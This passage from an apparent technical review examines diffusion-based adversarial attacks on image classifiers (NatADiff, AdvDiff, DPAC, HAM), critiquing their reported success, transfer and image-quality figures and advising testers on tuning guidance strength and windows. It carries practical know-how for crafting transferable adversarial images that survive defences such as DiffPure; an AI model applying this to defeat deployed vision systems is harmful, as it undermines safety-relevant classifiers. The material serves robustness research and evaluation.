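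The wording of the combined prompt had little effect, with eight versions averaging success rates between 54.7% and 62.4% over 150 images each. Guidance strength had a larger effect. In a test with 50 images per setting, raising it from 20 to 200 increased success against ResNet-50 from 38% to 96%, but worsened the FID to ordinary photographs from 234 to 319. At a strength of 50, this test gave 62% success, while the main run started at 50 and reached 96.9%. Retries at higher strengths probably explain the difference, although the published settings list retries for both.

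### Transfer and resemblance to natural errors

For the main comparison, Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per NatADiff run and counted any wrong label as a success. They chose the adversarial label either at random or by similarity, using the class whose name is closest to the true one according to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that relates text to images. (Their printed algorithm picks the least similar class, but the text makes clear that they mean the most similar.) ACA, another diffusion attack, changes the content of a source photograph. The transfer column is an average over the eight other classifiers, calculated from their results.

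| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success against ResNet-50 | Average transfer | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, real photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not given | not given |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| AdvDiff guidance, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff guidance, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
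| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff transfers best. Adversarial training gave two of the eight networks little protection, and their error rates were above 55%. NatADiff also transferred better than AdvDiff's guidance on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With random labels, its images made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 30.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for AdvDiff's guidance.

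The error rate for Stable Diffusion images with no attack is missing. A prompt that contains only an ambiguous class name can produce the wrong object, and classifiers may also misclassify unusual generated images. Two results suggest that this background rate is around 30%. AdvDiff's guidance with random labels transferred at 31.4%, 34.5% and 34.2% from three very different targets, and such similar rates would be unlikely if the attack were causing most of the errors. NatADiff at its weakest setting also gave average error rates of 29% to 34%. If this estimate is right, AdvDiff's guidance hardly transfers, and NatADiff with random labels adds about 20 percentage points to the background rate.

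The claim that NatADiff's images are closer to natural errors holds only for random labels. With similar labels, its FID to ImageNet-A is 95.9, worse than that of AdvDiff's guidance and even that of ordinary photographs. DiffAttack does slightly better than either version. Collins and colleagues attribute DiffAttack's and ACA's scores to the low FID of the photographs these methods start from, but their table gives those photographs an FID of 94.7, so that can't be the reason.

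Results against ViT-H, a large vision transformer, need particular caution. NatADiff with random labels fooled it 98.5% of the time, and the images transferred at an average rate of 70.0%, the highest for any target. But they had visible artefacts and an FID of 88.0, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the poor image quality inflated the success rate.

### Whether AdvDiff's changes are small perturbations

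Collins and colleagues claim that AdvDiff-style adversarial classifier guidance produces constrained adversarial examples, which are ordinary generated pictures with a small perturbation added. They show nearly identical pictures generated with and without the guidance, but their tests of defences are stronger evidence. When they averaged ResNet-50's answers over crops, rotations and a greyscale version, the attack success rate with random labels fell from 99.6% to 35.2% for AdvDiff's guidance and from 96.9% to 85.7% for NatADiff. NatADiff had an advantage here because it also optimises over transformations. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then denoises it, is a fairer test. It reduced the success rate to 35.0% for AdvDiff's guidance and 56.3% for NatADiff. In both tests, AdvDiff's guidance ended up near the estimated background rate, as if the defence had removed the whole attack.

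However, this baseline differs from the attack that Dai and colleagues published. The baseline runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and applies the classifier's gradient only from step 200 onward, when the composition is largely settled. A small change is therefore expected, and it doesn't show what the same gradient would do at earlier steps. The high similarity scores that Dai and colleagues report for their own version also suggest small changes, subject to the doubts already noted about what they compared.

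"Constrained" also implies a measurable size, which Collins and colleagues don't report. A tester can measure it by running DDIM from the same starting noise with and without guidance and finding the largest pixel difference. If that difference is below 8/255, running PGD on the unguided image would do much the same thing faster. The guided images would still count as unrestricted adversarial examples, since the definition sets no minimum distance. They would also be very likely to keep their true label, which is harder to guarantee for NatADiff.

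### When visible features make the true label doubtful

Adding features of the wrong class to an image eventually makes the classifier's answer correct. As Collins and colleagues raised the boundary weight, some images came to contain both objects, and in others the adversarial class completely replaced the true one. A school bus in front of a snowbank is still clearly a school bus, because snow often accompanies a snowplow but isn't one. But when a banana appears next to a burger, "banana" is a reasonable answer. ImageNet allows only one label per image, so counting that answer as an error tests the labelling rule more than the classifier.

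We can't tell from success rates when the images start to actually show the target class. If an image really shows a banana, every accurate classifier should label it a banana, so the attack appears to transfer well. Some of the rise in average success from 52.1% to 69.5% between $b=0$ and $b=0.5$ may therefore come from images whose true label has changed.

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 images each, generated at $b=0.2$, and asked whether they saw the true class, the adversarial class or neither. People chose the true class 91% of the time, the adversarial class 7% and neither 2%. That is reassuring for most images, but the study used only 148 easily recognised classes and didn't let people answer that they saw both. The best boundary weight also varied between pairs of classes, so a single default is risky. A tester can generate the same picture at several weights and use the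 highest one at which people who don't know the prompt still name only the true class.

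## How strong the guidance should be

Published guidance strengths vary widely. Huang and Tang use 0.3, Dai and colleagues use 0.7 on ImageNet, and Collins and colleagues start at 50. Each attack scales the gradient differently, so a tester has to find the useful range for their own generator and classifier.

### Too weak and too strong

If the guidance is too weak, the denoiser removes most of each shift and the classifier still returns the true label. Some weak attacks succeed but may leave the image barely across the classifier's decision boundary. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers when saving the file can then move the image back across, so success is best measured on the saved files.

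As guidance gets stronger, more of the shift survives denoising, and the success rate rises until it reaches its ceiling. Dai and colleagues found that the strength greatly affects AdvDiff's success rate, but they also say that results change little within an appropriate range. Both can be true if success rises steeply and then levels off. Image quality keeps falling as guidance gets stronger. An earlier version of their paper gives figures for ImageNet. The Inception Score, in the last column, uses the same classifier as FID. It is high when that classifier labels each image confidently and the images together cover many classes.

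| Guidance strength | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.1 | 267.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 245.5 |
| 0.75 | 16.8 | 240.1 |

At a strength of 0.5, the attack fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8% of its images. Raising the strength to 0.75 could gain at most 0.2 points, and it made the FID worse by 3.7. The final version of the paper uses 0.7 and reports the same 99.8% success with an FID of 16.2, roughly in line with the table. Other settings may have changed between the versions, but the final strength is probably higher than an undefended ResNet-50 requires.

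At a guidance strength of 10, Dai and colleagues got images with noisy textures. (Setting a separate factor, which controls how far they revise the starting noise, to 10 also gave noisy images.) One would expect this because the denoising network trains on images with a known amount of Gaussian noise, and a very large shift gives it an input unlike any of those. The network then removes only part of the shift, and the next step adds another before it can remove the rest.

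The pattern also appears with laser-scanner data. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* describes an attack on models that process this data, using guidance strengths of 3, 6 and 10. Each increase in strength hurt the target model's performance more and moved the generated scans further from real ones.

### Guidance as control energy

Lee and colleagues published DPAC (distribution-preserving adversarial control) in December 2025 to explain and reduce this loss of quality. "Control" comes from control theory, where an engineer steers a random process by adding a push to it. The energy of the control measures how strong the push is.

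The link between energy and image quality is easiest to see in a single DDPM step. Without an attack, the next image comes from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. If guidance moves the mean by $d$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the guided and unguided distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, over outcomes drawn from the first. In the earlier one-dimensional example, strength 1 moved a pixel value by 0.4 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of 0.08, and strength 10 moved it by 4 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of 8. A typical result at strength 10 is therefore about 3,000 times as probable with guidance as without it.

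The divergences of successive steps add up, giving the divergence between entire runs, from the starting noise to the finished image. Lee and colleagues work in continuous time, where a short interval $\Delta t$ adds noise of variance $g^2\Delta t$ and the control $u$ moves the image by $g\,u\,\Delta t$. Putting these into the formula gives $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2\Delta t$ for the interval. Girsanov's theorem, a result about how an added push changes the probabilities of random paths, makes the sum exact:

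$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{P}^u\,\|\,\mathcal{P}^0) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

Here $\mathcal{P}^u$ and $\mathcal{P}^0$ are the distributions of guided and unguided runs, and the right-hand side is the control energy. Under AdvDiff's update, $d$ is $s\,\sigma_t^2$ times the classifier's gradient, so doubling the strength $s$ quadruples the energy if the gradients stay the same.

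Lee and colleagues then derive a limit on FID in three steps:

1. The divergence between the finished images can't exceed the divergence between the whole runs, because ignoring the intermediate images never makes two processes easier to tell apart.
2. If the unguided images satisfy a condition called Talagrand's inequality, with constant $C$, the squared Wasserstein distance between guided and unguided images is at most $2C$ times the divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the images of one set to turn it into the other.
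3. If Inception-V3's features change by at most $L$ times the change in the image, the distance between the feature sets is at most $L$ times the distance between the image sets.

Together these give

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}} \;\le\; L\sqrt{2C\;\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{P}^u\,\|\,\mathcal{P}^0)} + e$$

where $e$ allows for the fact that FID treats the features as Gaussian.

The bound is good support for the general idea that a small push can do only limited damage. But a tester can't use it to predict FID, because nobody knows $C$ or $L$ for real images, and $C$ would be very large if the images form well-separated clusters. The bound also works in only one direction, since an attack with high energy might still produce good images. The FID in the formula compares guided images with unguided ones, while published FIDs usually compare generated images with photographs.

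DDIM is a further problem, because with $\sigma_t=0$ any shift makes the divergence infinite. Lee and colleagues, who tested DPAC with DDIM, acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to their implementation, because it adds shifts of a fixed length to the image. They use the energy as an approximate measure instead.

### Removing the part of the gradient along the score

A shift along the score, in either direction, changes how probable the image is, while a small shift at right angles to it leaves the probability about the same. Lee and colleagues blame the loss of quality on the first kind of shift. DPAC therefore splits the classifier's gradient $w$ into a part parallel to the score $s$ and a part perpendicular to it, and discards the parallel part:

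$$w_\perp = w - \frac{w\cdot s}{s\cdot s}\,s$$

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the gradient is $w=(2,-1)$ and the score is $s=(-3,4)$. Then $w\cdot s=-10$ and $s\cdot s=25$, so the part of $w$ parallel to $s$ is $-0.4\,s=(1.2,-1.6)$. Subtracting it from $w$ leaves $w_\perp=(0.8,0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $s$ because $w_\perp\cdot s=-2.4+2.4=0$. The table shows the first-order effect of a step of length 0.1 in each direction.

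| Direction of the step | Change in log probability of the adversarial label | Change in log density of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | +0.22 | −0.45 |
| Parallel part | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| Perpendicular part | +0.10 | 0 |

The whole gradient moves the image toward the adversarial label but also makes the image less probable. The perpendicular part of the gradient doesn't make the image less probable, but it makes less than half as much progress toward the label.

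At each guided step, DPAC takes an ordinary denoising step, computes the classifier's gradient on the result, projects the gradient in this way and divides it by its length. DPAC then multiplies the gradient by the guidance strength and adds it to the image. Compared with AdvDiff's guidance, the projection adds almost no computation, because the sampler has already calculated the score.

The projection is a reasonable heuristic, but the theory behind it has two gaps. First, the gradient always needs the least energy for a given first-order effect on the classifier, whereas Lee and colleagues state that the perpendicular direction does. In the example, the perpendicular step would have to be 2.24 times as long to match the whole gradient's progress, which takes five times the energy. They reach the opposite conclusion because their proof covers only controls that already preserve the distribution.

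The second gap is that no attack can preserve the distribution exactly. If the guided images had the same distribution as the unguided ones, the classifier would get the same share of them wrong, and the attack would have achieved nothing. DPAC can work because its projection doesn't meet the exact condition. The density stays constant when $\nabla\cdot(p\,u)=0$, where $p$ is the density, and this expands to

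$$p\,\big(\nabla\cdot u + u\cdot s\big) = 0$$

The projection makes $u\cdot s$ zero but leaves $\nabla\cdot u$, which measures whether the shifts at neighbouring points spread apart or come together. Lee and colleagues say their rule approximates the exact one, which would take too much computation. But the exact rule would also have no effect on the success rate, so the experiments have to show whether the approximation is useful.

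### DPAC's results on ImageNet

Lee and colleagues compared DPAC with the AdvDiff baseline, which keeps the whole gradient, using the same 100 ImageNet classes and the same ResNet-50 as the target. Both attacks started from the same noise and shifted the image only in the last 20% of the 200 DDIM steps. Each setting had 1,300 images, so the FIDs are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Attack | Guidance strength | Success rate | FID | Inception Score | Reported energy |
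|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff baseline | 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 33.30 | 10.0 |
| AdvDiff baseline | 1 | 100.0% | 34.98 | 32.19 | 40.0 |
| AdvDiff baseline | 2 | 100.0% | 34.66 | 30.72 | 160.0 |
| AdvDiff baseline | 5 | 100.0% | 39.90 | 24.77 | 1,000.0 |
| AdvDiff baseline | 10 | 100.0% | 69.37 | 20.62 | 4,000.0 |
| DPAC | 0.5 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 34.29 | 3.38 |
| DPAC | 1 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 33.04 | 13.50 |
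| DPAC | 2 | 100.0% | 33.90 | 31.48 | 54.02 |
| DPAC | 5 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 28.46 | 337.61 |
| DPAC | 10 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 22.86 | 1,350.43 |

At strength 10, the baseline's FID rises to 69.37, and its images have corrupted colours and textures and distorted shapes. DPAC's FID is 44.89, and its images still show coherent objects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the projection prevents image quality from collapsing. They also report that it uses about 66% less energy at every strength and reaches the best FID in the table.

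DPAC's images at strength 10 also differ in content from those generated from the same starting noise with weaker guidance, which Lee and colleagues expect at such a high strength. But nobody labelled the images, and the adversarial class in this test is often closely related to the true one, so some of the coherent images may show the adversarial class. For a tester, a clean image whose true class has changed is worse than a noisy one, because it is easier to mistake for a success.

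FID and Inception Score also give conflicting results for moderate attacks. Up to strength 2, FID improves slightly for both methods, while the Inception Score falls with every increase. Small shifts may restore some of the variety that classifier-free guidance removes, which would improve FID. The attack may also make Inception-V3 less confident, which would lower the Inception Score without any change that a person would notice. A tester who looked only at FID might conclude that an attack at strength 2 improves the images.

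### Whether the projection caused the improvement

The reported energies suggest that the two attacks differed in more than the projection. Lee and colleagues say that they measure the energy before dividing the gradients by their lengths, but the baseline's energy doesn't fit this. It is 40 times the square of the strength, which is what the 40 guided steps would give if each shift had a length equal to the strength and the definition's factor of one half were left out.

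DPAC's energies are just as regular, at 13.50 times the square of the strength. They fit a schedule that rises in a straight line from zero at the first guided step to the full strength at the last:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{39}\left(\frac{k}{39}\right)^2 = \frac{40\times 79}{6\times 39} \approx 13.504$$

This reproduces all five DPAC energies to the last printed digit. It also reproduces the energies that Lee and colleagues report for shorter runs. With 50 denoising steps, 10 of them guided, and a strength of 5, the energy is 250.0 for the constant schedule and 87.96 for the rising one.

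So the 66% saving comes entirely from the difference between the two schedules, $1 - 13.504/40$. A random direction would have given the same saving. Lee and colleagues instead interpret the saving as the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the score. For a random direction in a latent with 12,288 values, that share would average only 1/12,288.

They ran a control experiment that is also hard to reconcile with a share of 66%. With 50 steps and a strength of 7, they kept only the part of the gradient along the score. This fooled the classifier with 3.5% of the images and gave an FID of 58.44, while the whole gradient fooled it with 99.8% and gave an FID of 35.70. If the whole gradient lay mostly along the score, the two attacks should have had much more similar results. The control is good evidence that large shifts along the score are harmful. It also suggests that the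 ordinary gradient has only a small component along the score, so the projection has little to remove.

The different schedules could also explain the gap in quality at high strength. The next table ranks runs by energy, including a 50-step baseline.

| Energy | Attack | Strength | Denoising steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | DPAC | 5 | 200 | 35.09 |
| 1,000 | AdvDiff baseline | 5 | 200 | 39.90 |
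| 1,000 | AdvDiff baseline | 10 | 50 | 39.92 |
| 1,350 | DPAC | 10 | 200 | 44.89 |
| 4,000 | AdvDiff baseline | 10 | 200 | 69.37 |

FID rises with energy with both methods. Linear interpolation between the baseline's FIDs at energies of 1,000 and 4,000 gives 43.3 at an energy of 1,350, where DPAC's FID is slightly worse, at 44.89. At comparable energies, DPAC has no visible advantage at the high strengths where it was supposed to help most.

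Lee and colleagues list the rising schedule as the default for all their experiments, which would include the baseline. If the baseline really used it, its reported energies are wrong and the projection explains the gap at strength 10. The success rates make this unlikely. At strength 0.5, the baseline succeeded with 97.1% of its images and DPAC with 50.1%. The projection removes a part of the gradient that contributes almost nothing to the attack, so it is unlikely to cause such a large difference. Different schedules would explain it, because forty constant shifts of 0.5 have the same total length, 20, as forty shifts that rise from 0 to 1. The baseline at strength 0.5 and DPAC at strength 1 do have almost the same success rate, at 97.1% and 97.9%. The code would settle the question, but Lee and colleagues have only promised to release it on publication.

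The same pair of runs is the fairest comparison at low strength, and DPAC has the better FID, 34.58 compared with 35.35. The difference is small. When Lee and colleagues repeated a 50-step test with three random seeds, they got $35.26\pm0.50$ for DPAC and $35.70\pm0.54$ for the baseline, with identical success rates. Because the two methods share their starting noise, comparing them seed by seed would be more sensitive than comparing these intervals, but they don't report results for each seed.

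Another of their experiments happens to show how much results vary by chance. They measured angles in the projection in two ways, one of which multiplies every inner product by a factor that depends on the noise level. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the projection formula, so the two versions are the same method. Yet their FIDs at strength 10 were 35.05 and 34.74, and their success rates at strength 5 were 93.3% and 92.6%. Differences of 0.3 in FID between attacks therefore mean very little. Lee and colleagues also report that DPAC's advantage holds for other target classifiers, but the FID differences were only 0.07 for a vision transformer and 0.16 for WideResNet-50-2.

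DPAC may still give slightly better images at moderate strengths, but the experiments don't show whether the projection or the rising schedule is responsible. To separate their effects, someone could test the whole gradient and the projected gradient, each with a constant and a rising schedule, and compare the images at equal success rates. Until then, it makes sense for a tester who wants better images to try the rising schedule first, because it takes one line of code and doesn't need the score.

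### Strength and the number of steps

Lee and colleagues also found that the baseline's quality at strength 10 gets worse with more denoising steps, with FID rising from about 40 at 50 steps to about 70 at 200. They attribute this to errors from taking discrete steps, which DPAC's projection is supposed to cancel. But those errors should shrink as the steps get smaller. A simpler explanation is that the attack applies a fixed-length shift at each of the last 20% of steps, so going from 50 to 200 steps raises the number of shifts from 10 to 40.

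The damage is unsurprising given the size of the shifts. A latent with 12,288 values and a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 111. Forty shifts of length 10 add up to 400 if they all point the same way, more than three times the length of the latent. At strength 0.5 they add up to at most 20, or 18% of the latent's length, and that was enough for a success rate of 97.1%.

If the gradient is divided by its length, the strength therefore has to be adjusted when the number of steps changes. With four times as many guided steps, halving the strength keeps the energy the same. In the only pair of baseline runs that allows a check, this also kept the FID nearly the same, at 39.92 and 39.90. AdvDiff's DDPM formula needs less adjustment because its variance factor shrinks when the sampler takes smaller steps.

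### Choosing a strength

The practical way to choose a strength is to try several and compare the results across the whole range. A tester can start with strengths that roughly double each time, from one where the attack almost always fails to one where the images visibly break. Every strength, including zero as a control, should use the same starting noise, generator, sampler and number of steps.

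At each strength, the tester needs the success rate, at least one measure of image quality and a sample of human labels. Collins and colleagues did something similar for NatADiff's boundary weight. They tried six values from 0 to 0.5 and chose 0.2 partly because they inspected the images at that value and found no flipped labels or pictures of both classes. Recording the actual length of every shift is also useful. It takes almost no extra time and would have revealed the difference in schedules between DPAC and its baseline.

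If the test requires a single setting, the lowest strength that reaches the desired success rate is usually the best choice. In Lee and colleagues' results, that would be about 1 for the baseline, where the success rate is already 100%. The final figures should come from new starting noise, because picking the best of several results that vary by chance overstates how good it is.

Another option is to use weak guidance and make several attempts at each image. Dai and colleagues note that lower strengths give better images but make generation slower. If each attempt succeeds half the time, as DPAC's did at strength 0.5, five independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 97% of images. Some images are harder to attack than others, so the real figure would be lower. Results should include the success rate per attempt alongside the final rate after retries, because enough retries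 can make even a weak attack look reliable.

The full curve matters most when the test compares two attacks or two classifiers. The same strength gives a different total push in DPAC than in its baseline, so comparing them at a single strength is unfair. DPAC looks much weaker than the baseline at strength 0.5 and much better at strength 10. Two classifiers whose raw gradients differ in length have the same problem. Comparing success rates at equal image quality, or image quality at equal success rates, avoids it.

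## Which denoising steps to guide, and whether to revise the starting noise

An attacker can choose which denoising steps receive the target classifier's gradient. These steps make up the guidance window, and every choice of window has a drawback. The early steps settle the layout, so guidance there could change what the picture contains, but the classifier's gradient is nearly random because the image is still mostly noise. In later steps the gradient is useful, but little except fine texture can still change. In the last few steps, the denoiser also has little chance to remove what the attacker adds, so most of it stays in the image, including visible noise.

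### The variance factor as a schedule

AdvDiff's DDPM update multiplies the gradient by the variance $\sigma_t^2$. If $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$ on the usual noise schedule, the same gradient moves the image only 1/200 as far at the last step as at the noisiest. With the smaller of DDPM's two variances, the factor at the last step is zero. An attacker who guides every step is therefore already weighting the early, noisy steps more heavily. If the gradient had the same length throughout, the first fifth of the run would supply 36% of the total shift and the last fifth only 4%.

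That seems backwards for a classifier that can't handle noise, but the denoiser removes part of each shift, and how much depends on the kind of change. In the earlier Gaussian example, natural images have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction (a broad feature) and 0.01 in another (a faint pattern). A DDPM sampler keeps less of a shift than DDIM because its fresh noise gradually replaces what was there. On average, DDPM keeps the fraction $J$, the derivative of the ideal predicted clean image. Multiplying this fraction by the variance factor gives the effect on the finished image. The table assumes the same gradient at every step and sets a shift of the finished image to 1.

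| Step at which the image shifts | Size of the shift | Effect on the broad feature | Effect on the faint pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| 500 | 101 | 28 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 21 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 (finished image) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variance factor makes later shifts smaller, but they still have more effect on the faint pattern, so hidden perturbations come mainly from the end of the run. Broad features respond most to shifts in the middle of the run, but a nearly random gradient at that point would change the composition without bringing the image closer to the adversarial label.

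Shifts of a fixed size instead spread the attack evenly, so each fifth of the run supplies 20% of the total shift length. DPAC's rising schedule puts the largest shift at the last step, after which only the decoder processes the image.

The window of guided steps and the guidance strength therefore need tuning together. Under the DDPM formula, guiding only the last fifth of the steps at the same strength removes 96% of the total shift. Most of the removed shift contributed little to the attack, but the success rate may still drop.

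### AdvDiff's window

Dai and colleagues varied the timestep at which guidance starts, using ImageNet and ResNet-50. They concluded that guidance is ineffective early in the run because the target classifier can't classify such noisy images. They suggested training a separate classifier for those steps but left this to future work.

Dai and colleagues' supplement gives the range as (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet. Step 0 is the finished image, so guidance covers the last half of the 500 sampling steps for MNIST (250 steps) and the last fifth of the 200 for ImageNet (40 steps). They call this range the "noise sampling step", which is easy to confuse with their separate method for revising the starting noise. It probably does refer to the guided steps, because Lee and colleagues also cite AdvDiff for guiding the last 20% of steps.

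The printed algorithms guide every denoising step instead of restricting guidance to a window. Anyone who implements them as written will run a different attack from the one in the experiments, with five times as many guided steps on ImageNet.

Dai and colleagues don't explain why MNIST gets a wider window, but a likely reason is that a white digit on a black background stays legible under more noise than a photograph does. The right window probably depends on the classifier as well as the dataset. One way to choose it is to measure the classifier's accuracy on noised images at several steps and start guidance roughly where accuracy rises clearly above chance.

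### Early, late and full windows compared

Lee and colleagues compared three windows in DPAC's supplement, with 50 denoising steps, a strength of 5 and ResNet-50 as the target.

| Guided steps | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 0.25% | 40.43 |
| Last 20% | 93.30% | 34.46 |
| All | 93.38% | 34.71 |

Early guidance failed almost completely. Even the 0.25% may not be due to the attack, since the adversarial label was the next class in ImageNet's list and ResNet-50 probably gives that label to some ordinary images. The early shifts still damaged the images, as the FID shows. This fits the Gaussian example, in which early shifts can have a lasting effect on broad features but almost none on faint patterns.

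The late and full windows perform too similarly to rank. Their success rates differ by about one image in 1,300 and their FIDs by 0.25, while Lee and colleagues' repeated runs at a similar strength had confidence intervals of about ±0.5. They conclude that the late window offers the best balance. The figures support choosing it to save computation, because it needs 10 guided steps instead of 50, but not to improve image quality.

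The full-window result is also hard to explain. Lee and colleagues don't say how they spread the rising schedule over each window. If it rose from the first step to the last, the shifts in the final ten steps would total about 45 in length, compared with 25 for the late window. At a strength of 10, the late window's total is 50, and that attack succeeded on 99.3% of its images, so the full window should have done noticeably better than 93.38%. If the shifts were constant, the full window would include early shifts at least as large as the ones that damaged images in the early-window test, yet its FID is no worse than the late window's. Reading the code may resolve this, but until then the early and late results are more useful than the full one.

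The test also doesn't rule out early guidance in general, because DPAC gives the classifier the partly denoised image. An attack that instead gives the classifier the predicted clean image can start guidance earlier. NatADiff does so at timestep 700, though Collins and colleagues don't compare different starting points.

Ordinary guidance, by contrast, works best at middle noise levels. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that it is harmful at high noise levels and largely unnecessary at low ones. Restricting it to the middle levels improved the best FID on 512 by 512 ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40. Guidance toward a wanted class is of little further use once the object has formed, but an attack can still succeed then because it only has to change the classifier's output.

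During an attack, classifier-free guidance toward the true label may be counteracting the adversarial gradient. Switching it off in the late steps to save time, as their result might suggest, is therefore riskier than in ordinary generation.

Stopping guidance a few steps before the end is also worth testing, because the denoiser could then remove hidden perturbations. If the success rate falls sharply, the attack depends on those perturbations. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such a test.

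### Simulating the rest of the run

Another way to give the classifier a clean input is to finish the picture first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, do this at every guided step of their attack, HAM, which starts from a real photograph. They run DDIM backward for 12 steps of a 30-step schedule to get a partly noised latent, then denoise it again. Each of the 12 steps goes as follows:

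1. Simulate all the remaining denoising steps, decode the result and pass it to the target classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the current latent, back through the whole simulation.
3. Average this gradient with earlier ones, remove the part along the predicted noise, and take a sign-based step whose size falls with the noise level.
4. Reset the mean and variance of each latent channel to those of the unattacked photograph at the same step, then denoise once.

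The reset in the last part is meant to stop small shifts from building up into an input unlike those the denoising network was trained on. It takes almost no extra computation and could be added to other attacks on latents.

The simulations add $12+11+\dots+1=78$ denoising steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. This is practical only because the schedule is short. With a 200-step schedule and the last 40 steps guided, the same approach would need 820 simulated steps. HAM took 21.6 seconds per image, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack.

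Wang and colleagues designed HAM as an alternative to attacks that perturb a single latent and then denoise without further correction. They found that after a single perturbation, the noise predictions differed more from those of an unattacked run with each step. HAM's images stayed closer to the originals than DiffAttack's, with an LPIPS of 0.197 compared with 0.237, and fooled ResNet-50 almost as often, at 95.2% compared with 96.4%. But HAM also changes the diffusion network's attention layers and drops the text prompt, so these results don't show how much guiding several steps contributed.

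### AdvDiff's revision of the starting noise

AdvDiff also changes the noise from which sampling starts. Dai and colleagues call this noise sampling guidance. After a complete run, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the finished image $x_0$, adds it to the starting noise $x_T$, and samples again:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,(1-\bar\alpha_T)\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$$

The factor $a$ sets the size of the revision, and $1-\bar\alpha_T$ is practically 1. An earlier version of the paper uses ten runs and $a=1$ for MNIST, and five runs and $a=0.5$ for ImageNet.

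The appeal is that the classifier gets a clean image while the change goes in at the start, when the layout is still open. Unfortunately, the derivation doesn't support the formula. It begins with Bayes' rule for the starting noise, given the finished image and the adversarial label:

$$p(x_T\mid x_0,y_a) = p(x_T\mid x_0)\,\frac{p(y_a\mid x_T,x_0)}{p(y_a\mid x_0)}$$

The classifier's output depends only on the finished image $x_0$, so once $x_0$ is known, $x_T$ adds no information about the label. The fraction therefore equals 1, and the exact rule makes no revision. Dai and colleagues get a revision by replacing the numerator with $p_f(y_a\mid x_T)$, the probability the classifier would give if its input were the starting noise.

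They then approximate this probability with a first-order Taylor expansion around the finished image:

$$\log p_f(y_a\mid x_T)-\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0) \approx (x_T-x_0)\cdot\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$$

Such an expansion is accurate only when the two points are close. In the derivation for a single denoising step, they typically differ by at most about 0.14 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here one point is a picture and the other is pure noise, and they typically differ by more than 1. A change of 8/255, or about 0.06 on this scale, is often enough to change a classifier's answer completely, so a straight-line approximation is meaningless over the longer distance.

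### What the revision does in practice

A poor derivation doesn't prove that the update is useless. What the attacker needs is the effect of the starting noise on the classifier's final answer. If the sampler is deterministic and $S$ is the complete run from $x_T$ to $x_0$, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_T}\log p_f(y_a\mid S(x_T)) = J_S^\top\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$$

where $J_S$ is the matrix of derivatives of the finished image with respect to the starting noise. AdvDiff leaves out $J_S^\top$, as if changing a value in the noise changed the same value in the picture by the same amount. This avoids backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps, but the revision may point in the wrong direction.

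In the Gaussian example with DDIM, $J_S$ is 1 for the broad feature and 0.01 for the faint pattern, so the revision points in a helpful direction, but the sampler removes 99% of the faint pattern. If the classifier's gradient consists mostly of such patterns, the revision makes the starting noise less natural with little benefit. A real sampler is far from linear, so the revision may not even point in a helpful direction.

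With DDPM, revising the starting noise should do almost nothing. On the standard schedule, an average of only 0.6% of a change to that noise remains in the finished image in the broad direction, and less than a ten-thousandth of that in the faint one. The rest of the image depends on the fresh noise added at each step, which the printed algorithm doesn't reuse in the next run. Dai and colleagues used DDPM for MNIST, so their ten runs there were probably close to ten separate attempts.

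That affects how to interpret the finding that more repetitions raise the success rate. A DDPM attack that works one time in four would succeed at least once in ten independent runs for 94% of images, even without revising the starting noise. The published MNIST results don't include the success rate for a single run. A fair control would use the same number of runs, with new random starting noise each time.

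More repetitions also reduce image quality, which Dai and colleagues attribute to changes in the distribution of the starting noise. Larger revisions reduce quality too. In the earlier version of their paper, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 increased the FID on ImageNet from 13.1 at the default settings to 22.7 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.80. Raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced quality much less.

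Their own criticism of GAN attacks applies to revising the starting noise, which also moves the generator's input away from the Gaussian noise it was trained on. Rescaling the revised noise to mean 0 and variance 1 would correct its overall size but would not remove any pattern the gradient added.

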